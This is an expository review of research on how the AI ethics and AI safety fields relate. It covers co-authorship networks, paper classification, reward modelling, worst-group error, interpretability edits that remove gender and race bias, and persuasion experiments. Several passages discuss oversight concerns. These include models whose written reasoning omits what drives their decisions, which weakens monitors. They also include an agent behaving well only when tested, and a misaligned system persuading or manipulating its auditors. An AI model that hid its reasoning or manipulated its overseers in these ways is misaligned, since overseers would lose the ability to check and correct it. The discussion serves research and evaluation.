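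The remaining paths went through other people. After the same 100 removals, the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths, compared with 77.5% in the shuffled network. To show that the two communities would lose contact, Roytburg and Miller would have to count the pairs with no path left between them.

The best-connected authors probably do more than their share of the writing that crosses between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the top 400 from their data, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. A university that wanted the fields to mix might do well to hire one of these people. But the result falls well short of showing that the link between the fields depends on a few individuals.

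### Whether papers discuss the other field

Researchers can discuss how their field relates to another without working with anyone in it, or do the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied this discussion in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, whose October 2026 version covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are everything published at FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and from the work of 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

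They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
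|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the rest.

In compartmentalized coexistence, researchers present the concerns of both fields side by side but avoid the disagreements. A report might have chapters on fairness and alignment that are written by different people and don't cover what to do when the two conflict. Critical bridging means working on a shared problem while being open about where the fields disagree. Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as examples the attack on AI functionality by Raji and colleagues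 and the TESCREAL paper by Gebru and Torres. "Radical confrontation" seems a harsh label for the work of Raji and colleagues, who mostly argued from evidence about products that did not work.

About 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Most of the references that do appear are only citations or passing remarks. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, while safety papers are more likely to combine the two fields' concerns.

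The difference in hostility is statistically significant, but it comes from 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers, so it is weak evidence that ethics researchers are more hostile. The choice of sources may also have contributed to it, because FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, whereas much of the safety collection is technical work that has little reason to criticise another field. Safety researchers who want to criticise AI ethics can do it on online forums, which the collection leaves out. Researchers who think another field isn't worth reading are likely to write papers that never mention it, which the study would count as disengagement rather than hostility.

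### What disengagement means

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. Any paper that scores low on both scales counts as disengaged, whatever the reason. Someone who proves a theorem about robustness without mentioning fairness is probably keeping to their topic rather than refusing to discuss those tensions.

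The scoring was also strict because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told GPT-6 Luna, the language model that did it, that using the other field's methods or topics did not count as engagement by itself. An ethics paper about how companies train chatbots with human feedback, a standard safety topic, would get the lowest engagement score unless it discussed AI safety as a field. A technical paper that combined a fairness measure with a robustness method would count as integrated only if it treated them as the concerns of two fields and connected them. Nearly all of a centre's work might therefore count as disengaged, even if it was excellent and useful for both present harms and long-term safety.

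The two studies may be compatible, because many people could be working in both fields while very few write about how the fields relate. Suppose a researcher writes one paper about racial bias in a classifier and another about detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Roytburg and Miller would count this person as a mixed author, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would probably count both papers as disengaged.

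The model's scores may also be unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked them by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

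Reading the model's reasons is a sensible way to correct mistakes, since a person may miss a paragraph that the model found. But the higher figures no longer come from independent judgements and partly measure how persuasive the model was, so the first pair of figures is the better guide to how reliable the scores are. Changing a score from 2 to 3 is enough to move a paper from one mode to another, and people who know the subject well evidently found it difficult to choose between those scores.

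The other 100 papers in the check were a small random sample of the more than 3,300 that the model had classified as disengaged. If 2% of those classifications were wrong, about 67 papers would be in the wrong group, more than the whole critical bridging group, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 13% chance of containing none of them. With errors of this size, more than 90% of papers would still ignore the other field, but the order of the three rare modes could easily change.

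### Where the papers came from

The results of both studies depend heavily on their choice of sources. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports, although safety researchers often publish in these forms. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of their papers, while SaTML, the closest to a safety venue among the twelve conferences, supplied 112. The rest came from large general conferences, where they relied mostly on keyword lists to sort the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included safety preprints but took their ethics papers from only two conferences, so they missed ethics research in law and sociology journals.

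Roytburg and Miller's count can also miss reports that bring the fields together. The first International AI Safety Report lists Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson, both critics of the usual safety agenda, as co-authors with Stuart Russell. It was not a conference paper, so Roytburg and Miller could not have counted it. If they had, its long author list would have created thousands of links, many between people who may hardly have spoken to each other.

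Even a perfect search for papers would need a definition of the fields, and there isn't an agreed one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple idea that any research intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. On that definition, every study of a biased hiring tool belongs to AI safety, and most of the divide disappears. They point out that people in the field often don't use the term that way. The separation found by counting papers therefore depends partly on the definition chosen.

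Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields has become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that abstracts may also sound more alike because researchers now use AI to help them write.

### What people do outside their papers

Co-authorship networks show who has written together, but not how they met or what they had to believe to fit in. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied this in the safety community by examining its online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true.

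They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use technology ethically. The student joins a university group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides on a career reducing risks from AI and takes a job building language models. By the time their name appeared in a co-authorship network, the student's choices would already have been shaped by a reading list, a set of friends and a view about which harms matter most. A different student group might have led the same person to the FAccT conference.

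People with loose ties to effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, might look like committed members on paper. Ahmed gave examples in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to skip a term's teaching and do research. They treated it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed has also met people wearing clothes with the effective altruism logo who said they didn't agree with all of the movement's ideas but really liked the community.

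A shared problem might be enough to get the two groups working together in a joint centre if they differed only in their research topics. If they also have different friends and different ideas about whom to trust, they may need years in the same building. Ahmed and colleagues found in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that the safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which outsiders need time to earn.

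The study has its own limits. It appeared in a special issue on AI and the concentration of power, alongside the TESCREAL paper, and the contributors reviewed each other's work. That doesn't make the observations wrong, but a more sympathetic observer might have described the same friendships and forums as a healthy new field. Ahmed and colleagues also began in 2022, before AI safety attracted so much government money and so many new people, and they deliberately studied only the safety side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is little comparable research on the AI ethics community, so nobody can say whether it is any more open to outsiders.

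Neither community is as uniform as its label suggests. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and found more disagreement than expected with the field's standard views, such as the idea that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) questions whether "ethics" and "alignment" describe coherent communities. It still traces ethics to critical theory and the social study of science, and alignment to control theory. It attributes some of the animosity between them to a lack of real contact.

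### What data about centres would add

None of this research measures what happens inside a university centre. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted CHAI, Mila and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as safety organisations, although the last two also do other work. Co-authorship doesn't reliably show who works in the same centre, because two people who run a centre together may never write a paper together, and co-authors may live on different continents.

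*What holds AI safety together?* comes closest to providing evidence about institutions, but it is preliminary and covers only the safety side. It analyses 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Universities were more central to the network than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which wrote more papers but collaborated less with other institutions. Among the quarter of authors who did most to connect others, over 60% had more than one affiliation across their papers, compared with fewer than 10% of all authors. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, so people who change jobs may be the ones who hold the field together. The network may overstate the importance of universities, though. One reader commented that nonprofit fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might partly explain why universities look so central. The researchers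 replied that some fellows might also be listing their graduate programmes as their affiliation.

A researcher could check whether joint centres attract people who move between the two fields by looking up where staff did their doctorates and where they went after leaving. If a centre claims to cover both fields but its bias researchers all came from one department and its alignment researchers all came from another, the two groups may have little to do with each other. It would be a better sign if people who came to study discrimination sometimes left for jobs in AI safety, or the other way round.

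Supervision may be even more informative. A doctoral student with one supervisor from each field has to satisfy both for several years and learn the methods and literature of both fields. This is probably deeper contact than two researchers have when they appear on a list of twenty authors. Yet if the student publishes only on fairness, both studies would classify them as an ordinary ethics researcher. Universities usually know who supervises each student and who examines each thesis, so they could publish figures without much work.

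Joint grants would show whether anyone funds the two fields to work together. Records of these grants need to be detailed, because two professors can apply together and then divide the money. IVADO's list of its projects in Montreal is useful because it names the researchers on each one. Publications are a poor substitute for grant records, because the amount of research on a topic can be far out of proportion to its funding. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compares grants with research output, found that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

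Cambridge would be a good place to test whether putting people in one institute changes whom they work with, which a map of the whole field cannot show. A researcher could compare how many students, grants and papers its centres shared before and after they joined the same institute in 2023. The numbers would be small, and the researcher would also need to follow some similar centres that stayed separate, in case collaboration was increasing everywhere.

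## Which research methods serve both kinds of work

AI ethics and AI safety researchers can use the same techniques without meeting. A joint centre can benefit from this overlap, because people who disagree about which risks to prioritise may still have skills to teach each other. Four methods look useful for both kinds of work: learning from people's preferences, testing robustness, examining models' internal workings, and measuring persuasion. But experience with a near-term harm is only partly useful for a long-term risk, and how useful it is depends on the method.

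### Learning what people prefer

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train language models using human judgements. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes pairs of answers, and people pick the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

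Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers a to b is:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of r(a) minus r(b). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer a to the alternative. The gap between the two answers' scores that fits this split is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. This gap still reflects the preference of the other 40%, because a larger majority would have produced a larger gap. But a system that simply maximises reward will give answer a every time, since a has the higher score, and it would do the same if the split were 51 to 49.

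Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The best strategy is then to multiply the original model's odds of giving answer a by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 1, the new odds are 1.5 to 1, which happens to reproduce the 60/40 split. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the system gives answer a 98% of the time.

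The result also depends on how often the original model gave each answer. If it gave answer a 90% of the time, training with a β of 1 raises this to 93%, even though only 60% of people prefer a. Xiao and colleagues point out that this bias remains even if the reward model is perfect. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the system's answers match people's preferences exactly. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% compared with ordinary RLHF.

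The formula gives 0.41 whether six people in ten strongly prefer *a* or everyone finds the answers about equally good and picks *a* slightly more often, so matching the 60/40 split doesn't show what the split means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related criticism that paired comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, why they chose as they did, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good.

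*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) faced a similar difficulty with hate speech. Three people labelled each post in its data, and they often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A two-to-one split might reflect a difference in values or one person's misreading of the post. The paper suggests that reward models also hide such disagreements, but it did not test this.

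*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose values reward models learn. The study used seven open-source reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups of people. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Some also scored stereotyped answers higher, and prompting them to take a particular group's perspective did not fix the problem.

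These reward models are now several years old, so newer ones may favour other groups. The ranking may also be a weaker measure of values than it seems, because a model with no strong opinions will look most like a group whose members disagree with each other. Ethics researchers can still use the experiment to check a component that safety researchers often treat as a stand-in for "human values". Stray's proposal for politically neutral chatbots, which is based on finding answers that all sides approve of equally, is one alternative to letting the majority win.

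Preference learning also matters for the long-term risk that a capable agent will pursue the wrong objective. The robot in CHAI's off-switch paper is uncertain about what its owner wants. It could learn more from paired comparisons, without anyone having to write out the whole objective.

Methods that use human raters depend on those raters being able to judge what they see. Someone can tell whether a chatbot's answer is insulting by reading it, but may approve a long program without noticing a hidden flaw. Recruiting more varied raters helps when people disagree about values, but helps much less when all the raters make the same mistake, which is the greater worry with very capable systems.

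### Average error and worst-group error

Suppose a system has a 2% error rate on one group, which makes up 90% of its cases, and a 50% error rate on a second group, which makes up the other 10%. Its average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Its worst-group error, the error rate in the group where it does worst, is 50%, which is no better than random guessing on a yes-or-no decision.

Fairness and robustness researchers can use the same test to compare a model's performance across groups, provided they know which groups to compare. The calculation is the same whether a group making up 10% of the data consists of job applicants who speak a minority dialect or a self-driving car's journeys in snow.

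A system's worst-group accuracy is the lowest its average accuracy can fall when the mix of cases changes, as long as it does as well within each group as before. If the difficult cases grow from 10% to 60% of the total, average accuracy falls from 93.2% to 69.2% without any change to the system, but worst-group accuracy stays at 50%.

Improving accuracy for the worst-performing group may lower it for others. For example, retraining might raise accuracy in the small group from 50% to 80% but lower it in the large group from 98% to 94%, so that the average falls slightly, to 92.6%. An engineer who looks only at the average would reject the new version, while many people would think it much fairer. The same idea can apply to preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) mentions MaxMin-RLHF among several methods that take account of groups with different preferences.

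Fairness problems can also be robustness problems. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that summarise résumés and rank applicants. Changes that signalled a different race or gender affected the rankings, but changes unrelated to either could affect them about as much. Some of the unfairness may therefore come from models that are too sensitive to small changes in general, and making them more consistent would help everyone. That wouldn't be enough to make them fair, though, because a consistent model could still mark down every woman by the same amount.

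Safety researchers have long studied how systems behave when conditions change. Roytburg and Miller note that this was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave the field much of its technical agenda. An agent might behave well in the software its developers tested it in and badly in a system it has never used. If the developers can list the unfamiliar conditions in advance, they can measure worst-group error as an auditor of hiring tools does.

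The test is less useful if nobody knows what the groups are, and conditions that nobody has thought of have no test cases. Even for known groups, the test needs enough data. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 100 from the small group in the example, so a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

Error rates by group are less informative when someone is looking for failures to exploit. A failure that occurs once in a million random inputs hardly affects any group's error rate, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. CHAI's researchers beat superhuman Go programs this way. An agent that behaves well only during tests would be even harder to evaluate, because the group that matters is the occasions when nobody is testing it.

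### Removing gender and race from a model

Error rates show which people a model serves badly but not the reason. Interpretability researchers look for the cause inside the model, and some of their clearest experiments concern ordinary discrimination.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score perfectly in training from gender alone. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

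To see what the classifier was using, the researchers broke down the activity inside its language model into features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They found 67 features that mattered for the classification, looked at the text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women. They switched these 55 off, and in a further version they also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

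| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender measures how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer sorted people by gender. The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had never shown it a male nurse or a female professor.

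The experiment was also about long-term risk. Marks and colleagues compare it to training an advanced system with human feedback when people can't fully check its work. In training, good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins approval may look identical, as profession and gender did in this experiment. If researchers could find the features that track approval and switch them off, they might change what the system does later, when the two kinds of behaviour differ. Grants for alignment research partly funded the project.

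The comparison has limits. The language model had only 70 million parameters, the values adjusted during training. People know what gender looks like in a biography, but they may not recognise a feature for winning approval, or the model may spread that behaviour over thousands of features. The method also left some of the model's activity unexplained, and the problem could be in that part.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested larger models on a more realistic task, deciding whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. They instructed all the models not to discriminate, which nearly eliminated bias in a simple version of the task. When they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10%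 of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open-source models. They averaged a model's internal activity for each of two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference between the averages as a "gender direction". Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity along this direction to the midpoint between the two averages. For example, if men averaged 3 and women averaged −1, they would set the value for every résumé to 1. The edit usually reduced the differences to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, though the researchers had found the race direction using other data. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

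The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the race or gender signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This matters for long-term safety because monitors such as the UK AI Security Institute's read a model's reasoning to catch cheating. A model that leaves race out of its reasoning might also leave out something more dangerous. Karvonen and Marks suspect that reasoning is more revealing on difficult tasks, which a model needs to work through in steps, than on easier ones such as choosing between résumés, which it can do without them.

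The editing method needs examples of each group. Researchers can make as many matching résumés as they like, but they have no reliable collection of models that are sincerely honest and models that are secretly scheming. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) cites a finding that tools meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a "not". A researcher could make the same mistake with gender, but would probably notice when interview rates didn't change. If a lie detector failed on a capable agent, researchers might get no such warning.

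### Measuring persuasion

In persuasion experiments, researchers ask participants for their opinions, let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. A comparison group has no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a study of political persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and had a conversation with a chatbot, lasting nine minutes on average, that was meant to change their minds.

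A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

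Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which equalled or beat that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. So the technique that developers use to make chatbots helpful can also make them better at propaganda, on hardware that many people can afford.

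The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more falsehoods. In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

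For people studying disinformation today, these results suggest checking the accuracy of long, fact-filled conversations and worrying less about adverts tailored to each voter's personality. They also complement projects such as CIPHER, which tries to detect foreign interference, because detecting a campaign does not show whether it changed anybody's mind.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is closer to long-term risk. It compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Relative to a control group who had a conversation about something else, they also increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers for Save the Children did.

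The researchers warn that a misaligned system could use such skills on the people who audit it. When they made the AI write short messages at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that an organisation could reduce a system's advantage over its auditors by limiting how much it may write to them and letting them check its claims before they reply, though the system would still be persuasive.

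Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which is a bad sign for auditors. But the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. An auditor may hear from the same system every day, which could sustain the effect, but auditors also have colleagues, records and a professional reason to be suspicious. The experiments can't show which matters more.

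*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from other persuasion by defining it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. They instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative techniques and gave others only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

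Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed their minds. A centre therefore needs to measure both. Counting techniques is closer to the long-term worry when the model is given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate anyone. But the researchers still supplied the goal, so no experiment of this type can establish whether a future system would develop its own goal and manipulate people to achieve it.

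### How often the fields share methods

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for topics shared by the safety and ethics papers in their collection. They listed the risks each field studies and the remedies it proposes, then gave every paper up to three of these categories. Both fields work on explaining models, changing conditions, poor benchmarks and malicious use. Some methods appear mostly in one field. Safety papers almost never involve affected people in the research, and ethics papers rarely trace the internal circuits of a language model.

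They then compared the 59 papers that practise critical bridging (joint work that is open about disagreements) with the thousands of disengaged ones. Reward modelling appears in 15 of the bridging papers (25%) and in 10% of the disengaged ones. Adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) appears in 20% of the disengaged papers but in none of the bridging ones, where the same rate would give about 12 papers.

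Values seem to be the easiest subject for the two fields to discuss, probably because anyone designing a reward model has to decide whose preferences count. But discussing values doesn't always bring the fields together. Reward modelling is even more common in the 32 papers that attack the other field, at 37.5%. Some of those papers question whether a single target can represent values that people disagree about, which is the problem of the missing 40%.

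The scoring was too strict to show that nobody shares robustness methods. The experiments on biographies and hiring would probably count as disengaged, though they use safety researchers' tools to reduce discrimination. Among disengaged papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 17% of the ethics papers' categories came from the safety lists, and 28% of the safety papers' categories came from the ethics lists. One of them assigned these categories from titles and abstracts without an independent check, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that methods and problems cross between the two fields more than discussion of them does.

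Nearly half of the bridging papers address discrimination or toxic language as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Yet fairness methods are less common in papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own (18% to 25%) than in disengaged papers (30%). These differences are too small to be statistically reliable in a sample of this size, but they fit the idea that researchers find it easier to mention another field's problem than to learn its techniques.

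### When safeguards conflict

When a centre uses methods from both fields, one safeguard may undo another. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 review in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models against marginalised groups.

A filter can wrongly block a group's harmless messages if it learns to associate the group's name or dialect with abuse. Suppose 1,000 people each post one harmless message, and 100 of them write in a minority dialect. The filter blocks 1% of the messages in the standard language and 10% of those in the dialect. Its overall error rate is 1.9%, but 10 of the 19 blocked messages come from dialect speakers. Making the filter stricter might catch more abuse but also block more harmless messages from dialect speakers. Developers who make Mila's suicide filter more cautious would likewise need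 to know whose harmless conversations it flags.

Privacy and robustness can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that training a system to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A hospital that wants a model to reveal nothing about individual patients and resist tampering might need more data, or have to accept less privacy or less robustness.

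Respect for minority preferences can conflict with safety. Xiao and colleagues propose that a system give each answer as often as people prefer it. That seems fair if 40% of people want a different view of a political dispute, but if 5% of raters prefer an answer that explains how to make a weapon, the system would give that answer 5% of the time. Somebody has to decide which minority preferences to protect and which to overrule, because the formula applies to all of them equally.

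Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic research on how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. A joint centre is well placed to do this research. Its safety researchers could give every new filter to colleagues who study discrimination, and those colleagues could measure its errors for each group before its release. The safety researchers could in turn test models that their colleagues had edited for fairness, to check whether reducing bias had made them easier to attack.

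## Whether long-term research takes attention away from present harms

Even when the two kinds of research share methods, a centre has a limited number of jobs, so a director who hires someone to study scheming by AI systems may have to turn away someone who studies hiring tools. Many critics think that talk of AI destroying humanity similarly draws public attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of exploiting this by warning about the end of civilisation while European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes, which made those problems look small.

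The complaint usually takes a sentence, but it depends on four premises:

- Attention, money and talent for work on AI are limited.
- Long-term research draws on the same supply as research on present harms.
- What goes to long-term research would otherwise have gone to present harms.
- It would have done more good there.

Motives don't come into it. A company could try to distract legislators and fail, while a sincere researcher could distract them by accident.

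Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, contrasts two models of how neighbouring fields affect each other. If they share a fixed amount of attention, any attention one field gains is lost to the other. But publicity for one might also make people care more about AI's effects in general, and some of that interest could go to the other. Häggström, who works mostly on AI safety, thinks only evidence can show which effect is larger.

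That evidence is easy to misread. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, 60 of them on present harms. After a wave of warnings about extinction, they publish 300, with 120 on present harms. The number of articles on present harms has doubled, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. The effect of the warnings depends on what newspapers would have published without them. If new chatbots would have raised the total to 300 anyway, with the share still at 60%, there would have been 180 articles on present harms, so the warnings reduced that coverage by 60 articles. If the total would have stayed at 100, the warnings increased it by 60.

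### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided this problem by running experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

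Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant.

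| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

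The headlines made people more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not significantly reduce concern about immediate harms in any of the studies, and in Study 1 they increased that concern. Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the true effect in Study 3 could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the earlier studies rated one from each category.

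There seems to be no direct replication yet. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the results don't show whether they came to care less about bias.

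In a small earlier experiment, Friedrich (2023) asked 82 students about both AI safety and AI bias. Their concern about the two correlated at 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Thinking about one topic first did not lower concern about the other, whether students were asked about its importance, policies to deal with it or research funding. Students who thought about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against bias.

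A sample of 82 is too small to show much. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.47. If half the students started with each topic, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is far more than five headlines are likely to cause. The extra support for policies against bias may also be due to chance. Three questions in two directions make six comparisons, and if the order of topics made no difference, at least one would come out significant about a quarter of the time.

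### Staying worried but looking elsewhere

People can keep worrying about a problem while paying it less attention. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied this in the United States, Italy and China when Covid-19 arrived. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents before and during the pandemic and also found little sign that concern about climate change had declined.

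People's public writing changed more. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found that Twitter users expressed less worry about the climate when the pandemic was more severe. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, so this kind of distraction may be real but temporary.

Hoes and Gilardi's ratings measure worry more than attention. Asking people to rate immediate harms reminds them that those harms exist, which a distracting news story would not do. A better test of attention would record which articles people opened over the following weeks, or which problems they named without being given a list. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

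Existential risk may not hold the public's attention very well anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest.

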